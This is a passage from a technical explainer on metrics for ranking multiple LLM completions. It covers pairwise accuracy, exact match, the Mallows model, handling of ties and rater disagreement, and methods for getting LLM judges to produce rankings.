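The order A, B, D, C scores 50% because A and B are in the correct positions. The measure ignores the order of completions relative to each other. *Non-Autoregressive Sentence Ordering* gives the example of 2, 3, 4, 1, which scores 0 because every sentence has shifted, although 2, 3 and 4 are still in sequence. Conversely, a scorer that reverses three completions gets every pair wrong but still scores 33%, the same as guessing, because the middle completion stays in place.

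*Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) considers this kind of distance unlikely to work well for preferences. Such a distance is better suited to matching problems, such as tracking known objects with noisy sensors, where each assignment is either right or wrong. For preferences, the paper recommends Kendall's distance, Spearman's distance, or a variant of Spearman's that doesn't square the differences in rank.

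*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) gives more weight to the top places. With four completions, a correct first place earns 0.4, and the other places earn 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the human order is A, B, C, D, then A, B, D, C scores 0.7 and B, A, C, D scores 0.3, although each has two completions in the correct place. The order B, C, D, A still scores 0 because no completion is in the correct place.

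The published Long-RewardBench scores probably show exact match. Tang and colleagues give random-choice scores of 50%, 16.7% and 4.2% for sets of two, three and four completions, which are the chance levels for exact match. Their formula for the Rank Match Ratio implies 50%, 33.3% and 25%, because a random order of K completions puts each one in its proper place one time in K. No model in their results scores above 18.3% on sets of four, so all of them would be worse than guessing if the scores followed that formula. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some models failed to answer in the required format, which also lowers scores.

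### Six orders and their scores

The table applies the measures to six possible orders of the egg completions.

| Scorer's order | Correct pairs | Tau | Best on top | Exact match | In the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 of 6 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| A, B, D, C | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | Yes | No | 2 of 4 |
| B, A, C, D | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | No | No | 2 of 4 |
| B, A, D, C | 4 of 6 | 0.33 | No | No | 0 of 4 |
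| A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 | 0 | Yes | No | 2 of 4 |
| D, C, B, A | 0 of 6 | −1 | No | No | 0 of 4 |

Only best-of-N accuracy gives the rankings A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D different scores. Whether that difference matters depends on how the ranking is used. A developer who keeps only the top completion still gets the preferred answer with A, B, D, C, but gets the terser "Six minutes" with B, A, C, D.

Random guessing scores very differently on the three measures. For pairwise accuracy, a random order of K completions gets half of the pairs right on average, whatever K is. For best-of-N accuracy, it puts the preferred completion first one time in K. For exact match, it is right one time in K!, the number of possible orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1).

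| Completions (K) | Pairs | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 6 | 50% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 50% | 14.3% | 0.02% |

Seven completions can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so a scorer that guesses will probably match the human order on none of 1,000 prompts. A scorer that is somewhat better than guessing may also match none, and both would then have an exact match score of zero. Exact match also distinguishes scorers poorly on small tests. Liu and colleagues have only 33 sets of four reports, so one more exact match raises a model's score by about three percentage points.

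### Ten prompts, two scorers

Suppose two scorers each rank four completions for ten prompts. Scorer X gets the order exactly right on six prompts and exactly backwards on the other four. Scorer Y makes one mistake on every prompt, swapping two neighbouring completions. X gets 36 of the 60 pairs right and Y gets 50.

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
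| X | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y, if it always swaps the top two | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Y, if it always swaps the bottom two | 83% | 100% | 0% |

Y scores clearly higher on pairwise accuracy, and X on exact match. Either can score higher on best-of-N accuracy, depending on where Y makes its mistakes.

X and Y are the extreme cases, and they show how far the measures can diverge. Take four completions per prompt, a full gold order and equal weight for every prompt. For a given pairwise accuracy $P$, exact match is highest if the wrong pairs are packed into as few prompts as possible, as with scorer X. Every failed prompt then has no correct pairs, so exact match equals $P$. It is lowest if the wrong pairs are spread out, one to a prompt, as with scorer Y. Every failed prompt then still has five of its six pairs right, which gives

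$$P \le E + \tfrac{5}{6}(1 - E), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \max(0,\; 6P - 5) \;\le\; E \;\le\; P$$

A model with 90% pairwise accuracy can therefore have an exact match rate anywhere from 40% to 90%. If pairwise accuracy is 83% or lower, exact match can be zero.

The lower bound is a case of a general rule, which *Multi-label classification* (2020) uses for systems that attach several labels to one item. The share of items with any mistake is at most the number of labels times the share of labels that are wrong. Here the six pairs take the place of the labels.

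Pairwise accuracy constrains best-of-N accuracy even less. A scorer that ranks the best completion first is guaranteed to get only three of the six pairs right, and one that doesn't can still get five. If pairwise accuracy is P, best-of-N accuracy therefore lies between 6P − 5 and 2P, within the limits of 0% and 100%. At a pairwise accuracy of 75%, best-of-N accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

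### Why pair accuracies can't be multiplied

Exact match can't be calculated by multiplying pairwise accuracies, because the results for a prompt's pairs are not independent. They come from a single order, so some of them follow from others. If a scorer gets 90% of pairs right and a prompt has six pairs, multiplication puts the chance of getting all six right at 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%, but this assumes independence. For a scorer that guesses on the same prompt, multiplication gives 1.6% (one in 64), while the true figure is 4.2% (one in 24).

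Prompts also differ in difficulty, so mistakes tend to cluster on the harder ones. In Zhou and Li's results, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores the right completion above a wrong one in 70.0% of comparisons. Each prompt has three wrong completions, so cubing that figure gives an estimated best-of-N accuracy of 34%, but the actual accuracy is 49%. Multiplication can also give too high an estimate, as it does for scorer Y, where the estimated exact match is 33% and the actual figure is 0%.

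A better estimate needs a model of how orders go wrong. The usual choice is the Mallows model, which dates from 1957. It assumes that a scorer's orders scatter around the gold order, and that each additional wrong pair makes an order less likely by the same factor:

$$\Pr(\text{order}) = \frac{\phi^{\,d}}{Z}$$

Here $d$ is the number of wrong pairs and $\phi$ is a noise level between 0 and 1. At 0, the scorer always reproduces the gold order, and at 1 it guesses. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and for four completions it is

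$$Z = (1+\phi)(1+\phi+\phi^2)(1+\phi+\phi^2+\phi^3)$$

The three factors come from building the order one completion at a time, starting with A. B can go below or above A, C can go above up to two completions, and D above up to three. Each earlier completion that a new one is placed above adds one wrong pair and multiplies the probability by $\phi$.

All three measures follow from this. The gold order has no wrong pairs, so its probability, which is the expected exact match, is $1/Z$, as *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* (2025) notes. A formula in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024), by Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, gives the chance that the best completion comes first as $1/(1+\phi+\phi^2+\phi^3)$. The expected number of wrong pairs is the average number of jumps:

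$$\frac{\phi}{1+\phi} + \frac{\phi+2\phi^2}{1+\phi+\phi^2} + \frac{\phi+2\phi^2+3\phi^3}{1+\phi+\phi^2+\phi^3}$$

When $\phi$ is 0.3, $Z$ is 1.3 × 1.39 × 1.417, or 2.56, so exact match is 39%. The expected number of wrong pairs is 0.231 + 0.345 + 0.396 = 0.972 out of six, so pairwise accuracy is 84%. The table gives the results for other noise levels. Its last column gives the estimate from multiplying six pair accuracies.

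| Noise level φ | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Exact match | Multiplication estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% | 80% | 54% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 71% | 39% | 35% |
| 0.45 | 75% | 57% | 24% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 63% | 39% | 11% | 6% |
| 1 (guessing) | 50% | 25% | 4% | 2% |

Multiplication does little harm for accurate scorers under this model, but for weak ones it gives about half the true figure.

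The calculation assumes the same noise on every prompt, which is unlikely for real scorers. A scorer that ranks half the prompts perfectly and guesses on the rest also gets 75% of pairs right, but its exact match is 52%, more than twice the 24% in the table. An exact match far above the Mallows figure therefore suggests that a scorer's mistakes are concentrated on certain prompts, which is a good reason to report both measures.

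The relationship between the measures also changes with the number of completions. Boehmer and colleagues warn against keeping the noise level $\phi$ fixed while that number grows. At $\phi = 0.45$, going from four completions to seven raises pairwise accuracy from 75% to 82%, lowers best-of-N accuracy from 57% to 55%, and cuts exact match from 24% to 4%. Pairwise accuracy rises because, in the model, the new completions go at the bottom of the gold order, where they are easy to tell from those at the top.

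Boehmer and colleagues found that real rankings behave more like a variant of the model that keeps the share of wrong pairs constant as the number of completions changes. If pairwise accuracy stays at 75%, going from four completions to seven lowers best-of-N accuracy from 57% to 44% and exact match from 24% to 1.4%. Under either version of the model, the effect of changing the number of completions can be mistaken for a change in the scorer.

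### Averaging over pairs or over prompts

Wen and colleagues calculate pairwise accuracy by dividing the number of correct pairs by the number of pairs, and exact match by dividing the number of exact matches by the number of prompts. If every prompt has the same number of recorded pairs, averaging pairwise accuracy over pairs gives the same result as averaging it over prompts. Otherwise, the two averages can disagree about which of two models is more accurate.

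Suppose a test has nine prompts with two completions each, which give nine pairs in total, and one prompt with nine completions, which gives 36 pairs. One scorer orders all nine pairs from the two-completion prompts correctly, but only 18 of the 36 pairs from the other prompt. A second scorer orders five of the nine pairs correctly and all 36 of the others.

| Scorer | Correct pairs | Average over pairs | Average over prompts |
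|---|---|---|---|
| Good on short prompts | 9 + 18 of 45 | 60% | 95% |
| Good on the long prompt | 5 + 36 of 45 | 91% | 60% |

The average over pairs is the chance that the scorer ranks a randomly drawn pair correctly. The average over prompts is the expected accuracy on a randomly drawn prompt, which is usually more relevant because users send prompts. But it gives a prompt with two completions, which can only score 0 or 1, as much weight as a prompt with 36 pairs.

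*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* both calculate tau for each prompt and then average over prompts. The relation τ = 2P − 1 then holds only if pairwise accuracy, P, is also calculated for each prompt and averaged over prompts. The scorer that is good on short prompts has an average tau of 0.9, but its pairwise accuracy pooled over all pairs is 60%, which would give a tau of 0.2 in the formula.

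For CheemsBench, Wen and colleagues calculate their measures separately for each category of prompt and average the results, so a small category can count as much as a large one.

### Correcting for chance

A score of 60% is poor on pairs, where guessing gets 50%, and impressive as an exact match on four completions, where guessing gets 4.2%. The standard correction rescales the score so that guessing gets 0 and perfection gets 1:

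$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance level}}{1 - \text{chance level}}$$

Correcting pairwise accuracy P for chance gives 2P − 1, which is Kendall's tau. For best-of-N accuracy, the correction is the rescaling that Boehmer and colleagues apply to the probability that the best item comes first. Scorer X, with 60% on all three measures, has corrected scores of 0.20 for pairwise accuracy, 0.47 for best-of-N accuracy and 0.58 for exact match.

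The correction makes scores comparable at the two ends of the scale but not in the middle. Under the Mallows model with a noise level of 0.45, the same scorer gets corrected scores of 0.51 for pairwise accuracy, 0.43 for best-of-N accuracy and 0.21 for exact match. A corrected exact match of 0.3 may therefore reflect a better scorer than a corrected pairwise accuracy of 0.5.

If a test mixes sets of different sizes, each size needs its own chance level. Liu and colleagues combine 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four into one overall score. Their published figures fit a calculation that averages best-of-N accuracy and exact match within each size, then weights the sizes by their number of prompts. A scorer that guessed would get

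$$\frac{160 \times 50\% + 138 \times 25\% + 33 \times 14.6\%}{331} = 36\%$$

The 25% is the average of 33.3% and 16.7%, and the 14.6% is the average of 25% and 4.2%. Two of the 19 models tested score 36.7% and 36.4% overall, which is no better than guessing. Another two score 31.1% and 25.7%, so their corrected scores are negative. A negative score can mean that a model tends to prefer the worse reports or that it often fails to give a usable answer, and you can't tell which from the overall score.

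## What happens when completions tie or raters disagree?

The formulas so far assume that each prompt's completions have one correct order, with no ties. Real datasets often violate this assumption because a rater gives two completions the same mark or raters disagree about the order.

### Where ties come from

A scale with few levels must give many completions the same score. If raters use five levels equally often, two random completions tie 20% of the time, and they tie more often if raters use the levels unevenly. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score the same 15,406 UltraFeedback completions on several scales. The ranges cover the three judges.

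| Scale | Two random completions get the same score | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 40–47% |

The 0–100 scale prevents fewer ties than its 101 levels suggest, because 75% to almost 100% of the judges' scores are multiples of five. It produces about as many ties as a scale with seven to ten equally used levels.

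In UltraFeedback's own gold scores, Gondara and colleagues found a tie for the top score in 28% of 4,000 sampled prompts. The share with a tie anywhere in the order must be at least that high. The pairs missing from the dataset's published count give a rough upper limit. There are 0.68 of them per prompt, so if all are ties, at most 68% of prompts have one. (This assumes that both figures rest on the same set of GPT-4's marks.)

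Scorers that output decimals almost never tie. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, studied programs that score machine translations. Two programs trained to output decimals gave both translations the same score in 0.1% to 1.3% of pairs, while GPT-4, prompted for a score, did so in 47% to 70%. The human scores tied in 42% to 53%. A reward model also outputs decimals, so it will almost never reproduce a tie in the gold order.

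### What a tie does to the score

Suppose the gold order for the egg question is A, then B and C tied, then D. A reward model will output either A, B, C, D or A, C, B, D, neither of which exactly matches the gold order. If the test counts both as failures and a share *t* of prompts has a tie, a perfect scorer exactly matches the gold order on only 1 − *t* of prompts. With four completions, a random order matches on (1 − *t*)/24 of prompts.

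A test can instead accept either order of B and C. Two of the 24 possible orders then pass, so the chance level for that prompt doubles to 8.3%. With a three-way tie, six orders pass and the chance level is 25%.

Some datasets turn ties into arbitrary preferences, which a scorer can match only by chance. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the two-completion version of UltraFeedback. Two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois contain the same facts and both score 8.5, but the dataset labels one as preferred.

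The table shows the effect on exact match for four completions, with at most one tied pair per prompt. The percentages are for *t* = 28%.

| Treatment of ties | Perfect scorer | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 1 − *t* = 72% | (1 − *t*)/24 = 3.0% |
| Pick an arbitrary gold order | 1 − *t*/2 = 86% | 1/24 = 4.2% |
| Accept either order | 100% | (1 + *t*)/24 = 5.3% |
| Drop the prompts | 100% | 1/24 = 4.2% |

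UltraFeedback's true share of ties could be well above 28%. If it were 68%, the ceiling in the first row would fall to 32% and the chance level to 1.3%. Ties may therefore help explain why all of Chen and colleagues' reported exact-match scores on UltraFeedback are below 4.2%.

Ties lower pairwise accuracy much less. If 28% of prompts have one tied pair out of six, only 4.7% of all pairs are tied, and a perfect scorer still gets 95% when ties count as failures. Only ties for first place affect best-of-N accuracy.

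### Leaving ties out

The simplest remedy is to drop pairs that are tied in the gold order. Zhou and colleagues do this in RMB, where the two completions in every pair have different scores. A perfect scorer can then get full marks, but the test no longer measures whether a scorer recognises that two completions are equally good.

Dropping the pairs that the *scorer* ties is riskier, because a scorer could then raise its accuracy by declaring a tie whenever a pair is hard. Deutsch and colleagues found a version of this problem in a 2022 contest between translation scorers. The contest used a form of Kendall's tau that is undefined when a scorer gives equal scores to all translations of a sentence, and those sentences were left out of the scorer's average. MaTESe beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773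 sentences, Metric-X got 0.296.

RewardBench 2 keeps ties and gives partial credit for them. A judge that gives the correct completion the same top rating as one wrong completion earns half a point. A three-way tie earns a third and a four-way tie a quarter, which is what breaking the tie at random would earn on average. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a collection of results for 188 scorers on this benchmark, about 2% of individual results are such fractions. The share is probably higher for judges that give ratings, since Malik and colleagues found that these judges often repeat a rating within a set of four completions.

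### A tolerance of 0.01

If a scorer gives decimal scores, two close scores can also count as a tie. Chen and colleagues use this rule for AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which four people vote on each pair. When the vote splits evenly, they count a language model as correct if the probabilities it gives the two completions differ by less than 0.01.

That tolerance is far too wide for whole completions. In the egg example, the 20-token completion A has a probability of about 0.00004, and longer texts have much smaller ones. Any two probabilities this small differ by less than 0.01, so the rule as written would mark nearly every tie correct for every model. Adding the tied pairs to the test would therefore raise all the scores.

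The published scores fall instead when ties are included. Gemma-7B, for example, scores 40.4% without ties and 35.2% with them, but would have scored about 48% if it had got every tie right. All 14 models keep 86% to 87% of their original score, as they would if 13% to 14% of pairs were ties and the models got all of them wrong. The code may have compared log-probabilities, which usually differ by whole units and so almost never come within 0.01 of each other.

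The length-normalised scores also fall by more than the ties can explain. Gemma-7B drops from 53.6% to 40.6%, although counting every tie as a failure would leave it at about 46%. Its chat version, Gemma-7B-IT, scores 15.8% in one table and 41% in another that should show the same result. The figures that include ties are therefore best ignored. This doesn't affect the paper's main results, which leave out tied pairs.

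### Tau-b

Tau-b is a version of Kendall's tau designed for data with ties. Let $C$ and $D$ be the numbers of correct and wrong pairs, $T_g$ the pairs tied only in the gold order, and $T_s$ the pairs tied only by the scorer. Then

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_g)(C+D+T_s)}}$$

Tau-a, the plain version, divides by the total number of pairs. Tau-b divides by a smaller number when there are ties, so a scorer that gives only a few distinct scores can still reach a high value.

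Gondara and colleagues object that tau-b's correction for ties favors coarse scorers. If a judge accepts egg completions A and B and rejects C and D, it gets four pairs right and ties the other two. Its tau-a is 4/6, or 0.67, but its tau-b is 4/√24, or 0.82. A developer who wants the best completion must still choose between A and B at random.

In their data, tau-b is also higher for the method that is worse at choosing a completion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a tau-b of 0.548 when it accepts or rejects completions, against 0.515 when it scores them from 0 to 100. But it picks a completion with GPT-4's top score for only 50.5% of prompts when accepting or rejecting, against 60.7% when using the 0–100 scale.

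Tau-b also gives no credit for correctly predicting a tie. Deutsch and colleagues compare two scorers on six items, four of which are tied for last place in the gold order. One scorer reproduces the tie but swaps the top two items, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. The other orders the top two correctly but also ranks the four tied items, so it gets six pairs wrong. Their tau-b values are almost the same, 0.78 and 0.77.

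### Tie calibration

Deutsch and colleagues prefer a pairwise accuracy that counts a tie as a third possible answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + T_{\text{both}}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$T_{\text{both}}$ is the number of pairs tied in both the gold order and the scorer's. The two scorers above now get 93% and 60%.

A reward model would do badly on this measure because it never gives two completions the same score. Tie calibration therefore counts two completions as tied when their scores differ by less than a threshold, which is set for each scorer to maximize its accuracy. In the egg example, the reward model's scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. If B and C are tied in the gold order, the model gets five of six pairs right without a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 makes B and C a tie, so the model gets all six right.

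The thresholds don't always carry over to new data. For English–German translation, a threshold chosen on one year's data changed another year's accuracy by only 2%. For Chinese–English, the threshold did not carry over, probably because the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore set the threshold on the test data itself, which they consider fair as long as they do the same for every scorer.

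Accuracy with ties also needs its own baseline. On the English–German data, a scorer that called every pair a tie would get 53.4%, and the best of 17 real scorers got 60.5%.

Tie calibration can't fix exact match, because it applies a threshold to each pair of completions, and the pairwise results may not form a consistent ranking. With a threshold of 1.2 on the egg scores, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A still beats C.

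Ties can also be part of the reward model's training. Guo and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model with a margin α that one completion must clear to win:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - \alpha)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. If α is 0.5, B beats C with probability 0.50, loses with probability 0.27 and ties with probability 0.23. A and D, whose scores are further apart, tie with probability only 0.07. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way predicted preferences better than models trained with DPO.

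### Questions with several right answers

RewardBench 2 has a separate set of 102 prompts, called Ties, for questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A scorer has to put every right answer above every wrong one, and the order of the right answers doesn't matter. A random order of three right and three wrong answers would do this one time in 20.

The set also has a margin test, in which the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red", "green" and "blue" scores of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2, and every wrong answer 1.0. It passes both tests, since the right answers differ by at most 0.8 and the lowest of them beats the wrong answers by 1.2. If the right answers instead get 5.0, 3.0 and 2.0 and the wrong ones 1.5, every right answer still outscores every wrong one, but the model fails the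 margin test because red beats blue by 3.0 and blue beats the wrong answers by only 0.5. The margin test works only for scorers that output numbers.

A score on Ties combines the two tests. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same data, and the one based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 87.6%, while the one based on Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model of similar size, scored 60.6%. The benchmark's overall score weights its six sets equally, so each prompt in Ties, a smaller set, counts almost five times as much as one of the 495 prompts in the largest set.

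### How often raters disagree

In AlpacaFarm, a tie means that two people preferred one completion and two preferred the other. All four may have had clear preferences, so a tie is weak evidence that the completions were equally good.

Raters often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed on about 73% of pairs, and a second group of contractors on 77%. For RMB, Zhou and colleagues asked three people to judge sampled pairs without allowing ties. People and GPT-4 agreed on 75.4% of pairs about helpfulness and 78.0% of pairs about harmlessness. The UltraFeedback team's figure is much lower, at 59.7%, but its students could also declare a tie. Corrected for chance, agreement is 0.40 for UltraFeedback and 0.51 for RMB's helpfulness pairs.

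Agreement between raters limits how often any scorer can match a single rater's label, but that limit can be higher than the agreement rate. Suppose 84% of people share the majority view on every pair. Two of them then agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a scorer that always picks the majority's choice matches a single rater's label 84% of the time. Now suppose people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two raters again agree 73% of the time, but no scorer can exceed 73%. An agreement rate of 73% therefore implies a limit between 73% and 84%.

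If disagreement is spread evenly across pairs, collecting more votes per pair raises the highest score a model can reach. The majority of three raters then matches the majority view of the whole population 93% of the time. If the disagreement is instead concentrated in evenly split pairs, more votes don't help, because those pairs have no majority to find.

Disagreement lowers exact match much more than pairwise accuracy, because a single differing pair makes two orders different. The Mallows model roughly estimates the size of this effect. With four completions and a noise level of 0.3, two raters would agree on 74% of pairs, close to the InstructGPT figure.

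| | Pairs | Best of four | Whole order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree with each other | 74% | 55% | 20% |
| A scorer that knows the consensus order agrees with one rater | 84% | 71% | 39% |

The 55% is also close to the roughly 60% that Ziegler and colleagues found when researchers chose the best of four completions. If the gold orders come from single raters like these, an exact-match rate of 39% is already perfect performance.

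### Merging several rankings

When several people rank the same completions, dataset builders usually merge their rankings into one gold order. Chen and colleagues assume that a merged order already exists and call the best way to merge rankings an open research question.

The obvious method is to take a majority vote on each pair, but the results can contradict each other. Suppose three raters rank completions F, G and H:

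| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | G | H |
| 2 | G | H | F |
| 3 | H | F | G |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer F to G, raters 1 and 2 prefer G to H, and raters 2 and 3 prefer H to F. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, so any ranking of the three completions contradicts at least one of them. The highest possible pairwise accuracy is therefore 67%, and an exact match is impossible. If three raters ranked three completions at random, a cycle would occur 5.6% of the time.

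The Borda count avoids cycles by giving points for each place. With three completions, first place gets two points, second place one and third place none. In the example, F, G and H get three points each, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie. The Borda count can also overrule a majority. If three raters rank four completions A, B, C, D and two rank them B, C, D, A, then B wins with 12 points to A's nine, although three of the five raters put A first.

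OpenAssistant uses a method called ranked pairs, which fixes the order of each pair from the largest majority to the smallest and skips any pair that would complete a cycle. Suppose nine raters prefer F to G by 7–2, G to H by 6–3, and H to F by 5–4. The method fixes F above G and G above H, then skips the last pair. The gold order is F, G, H, so a scorer that puts H above F is marked wrong, although five of the nine raters agree with it on that pair. In the three-rater example, all the majorities are the same size, so the method needs an extra rule to choose where to start.

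Dataset builders can also leave disputed pairs unordered, as in CheemsBench. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 842 prompts whose instructions contain several requirements. One completion ranks above another only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. Two people then checked each ordered pair, and the team kept the 71.2% that both confirmed. On average, a prompt has about seven completions and 11 ordered pairs, roughly half of all possible pairs.

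Even on this filtered data, people who ranked the completions reached a tau-b of only 0.755, and the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609. Judges can score a completion by the share of requirements it meets. That scale is coarse, so the objection to tau-b applies here too.

A merged order also omits how close the vote was. A 5–4 vote and a 9–0 vote both become one correct answer, so a scorer loses as much credit for picking a completion that four of nine raters preferred as for picking one that none did. A test that kept the votes could instead give credit equal to the share of raters who made the same choice as the scorer, which would be 44% in the first case and zero in the second.

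Close votes may also come from groups with different values. In the earlier example of a user struggling with a loss, suppose 60% of people want the secular reply and 40% want the religious one. If the gold order always puts the secular reply first, a scorer can get 100% on such prompts by doing the same, even though 40% of people prefer the religious reply.

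## How can a language model acting as judge be made to rank several completions?

Researchers can ask a judge to rate each completion alone, compare two completions at a time, or rank the whole list in one prompt. Because a judge writes text, they also have to decide how to turn its answers into an order, whereas a reward model's scores only need to be sorted. The same judge can produce different orders depending on which of the three methods they choose.

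### What each method costs

The table counts calls, meaning one prompt to the judge and one answer back.

| Method | Calls for 4 completions | Calls for 8 | Result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each alone | 4 | 8 | An order with ties | Equal ratings |
| Compare every pair | 6 | 28 | An order, if the verdicts are consistent | Cycles |
| Compare every pair both ways round | 12 | 56 | The same | Cycles and split verdicts |
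| Knockout | 3 | 7 | The best completion only | One wrong verdict can remove the best |
| Rank the list in one prompt | 1 | 1 | A full order | Sensitivity to list position |

Comparing all the pairs takes many more calls than ranking the whole list at once, but the difference in price is smaller because a prompt containing the whole list is longer. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) compared the two methods on 15 items. Ranking the list took one call, 98 seconds and $0.02. Comparing all the pairs took 105 calls, 42 minutes and $0.47, about 24 times the price. The two orders matched the reference order about equally well, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.85.

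A list of completions also has to fit in the judge's prompt. Liu and colleagues used research reports of mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens as completions and found that most open-source models could not process more than two at once.

### Rating each completion alone

A judge that sees one completion at a time can't compare it with the others, and it tends to give the same few scores. In Liu and colleagues' test, judges scoring reports out of 100 most often gave 80 or 85. Judges that saw the reports together did much better, by an average of 24.8 points on pairs, 26.0 on sets of three and 28.4 on sets of four. When DeepSeek-V3 rated reports separately, it got 50.6% on pairs and 16.6% on sets of four. The 16.6% appears to be an average of best-of-N accuracy and exact match. If so, guessing would get 14.6%.

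The design of this test probably makes ratings look worse than they would elsewhere. A tie counts as an error, although breaking it at random would sometimes give the right answer. The test also includes only sets of reports with close gold scores, within 10 points for one source of questions and 30 for the other. This leaves out comparisons between good and terrible reports, which a judge can still get right even if it rounds its ratings to numbers like 80 or 85.

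Ratings work better when the judge has something specific to check. In IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues gave judges a checklist of each prompt's requirements and rated each completion by the share it met. This method takes one call per completion. Gemini 3 Flash reached a tau-b of 0.572 with the checklist and 0.513 when it compared pairs. Qwen-3-32B reached 0.285 with the checklist and 0.129 with pairs.

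The judges did not get the checklist when they compared pairs, so the result doesn't show that rating itself is better. For the strongest judges, rating's advantage also came almost entirely from longer conversations and from requests with a system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. When these instructions conflicted with the user's, judges comparing pairs often preferred the completion that obeyed the user. On simple one-turn requests, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better by comparing pairs (0.589 against 0.561).

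### Turning pairwise verdicts into an order

Suppose a judge compares all six pairs of egg completions. It prefers A to B for the extra step, B to C because B answers the question, and C to A, perhaps only because C came first in that prompt. It also prefers all three to D. Five of the six verdicts match the gold order, but A, B and C form a cycle, as in the majorities of three raters in the earlier example.

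A round robin compares every pair, and the simplest way to use the results is to count wins. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) traces this method, now known as Copeland's, to the thirteenth-century writer Ramon Llull. The team gives a completion 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. In the egg example, A, B and C each get 1 point and D gets −3, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie for first place. *BlitzRank* (2026), a paper on ranking documents, also deliberately puts the members of a cycle in one tied tier.

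Wen and colleagues convert the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) sets out one version step by step. Every completion starts at 1500, and each comparison moves points from the loser to the winner:

$$\text{points moved} = 32\,(1 - E), \qquad E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{loser}} - R_{\text{winner}})/400}}$$

$R$ is a completion's current rating, and $E$ is the probability that the winner would win, given by the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. If the two ratings are equal, $E$ is 0.5 and 16 points move from the loser to the winner. More points move when the win was less likely. The program goes through all the comparisons repeatedly until the ratings settle, or for at most 100 passes.

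If the verdicts contain a cycle, the ratings never settle, and the final ranking depends on the order in which the program processes the pairs. If it processes them as AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD, B finishes about 17 points ahead of A and C, which are almost level. If it processes BC before AC, with the same verdicts, B and C finish almost level and A is about 17 points behind. Fitting Bradley-Terry strengths to all the verdicts at once avoids this problem and gives A, B and C equal strengths.

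*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures inconsistency as the number of cycles divided by the number of sets of three completions. The four egg completions contain four such sets, one of which is a cycle, so the rate is 25%. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would also average 25%. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. With eight completions, which contain 56 sets of three, even a rate of 4.7% would mean between two and three cycles per prompt.

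Asking the judge about each pair several times and taking the majority verdict helps a little. In IF-RewardBench, seven votes per pair raised GLM-4.6's tau-b from 0.270 to 0.304, and nine votes gave no further improvement. Seven votes on each of the 28 pairs from eight completions would take 196 calls.

### Finding only the best

A developer who needs only the best completion can skip most of the pairwise comparisons. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) shuffle the completions, compare the first two, and then compare the winner so far with each remaining completion in turn. This takes K − 1 comparisons but doesn't reliably rank the losers, so it can provide best-of-N accuracy but not pairwise accuracy or exact match.

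With the cyclic verdicts from the egg example, the result depends on the shuffle:

| Shuffled order | Comparisons | Returned as best |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A beats B, C beats A, C beats D | C |
| B, C, A, D | B beats C, A beats B, A beats D | A |
| C, A, B, D | C beats A, B beats C, B beats D | B |

Whichever of A, B and C comes last in the shuffle always wins, so the knockout returns the gold best completion one time in three. Breaking the round robin's three-way tie at random would give the same odds and take twice as many calls. But the round robin at least reveals the tie, which the knockout hides by returning a single winner.

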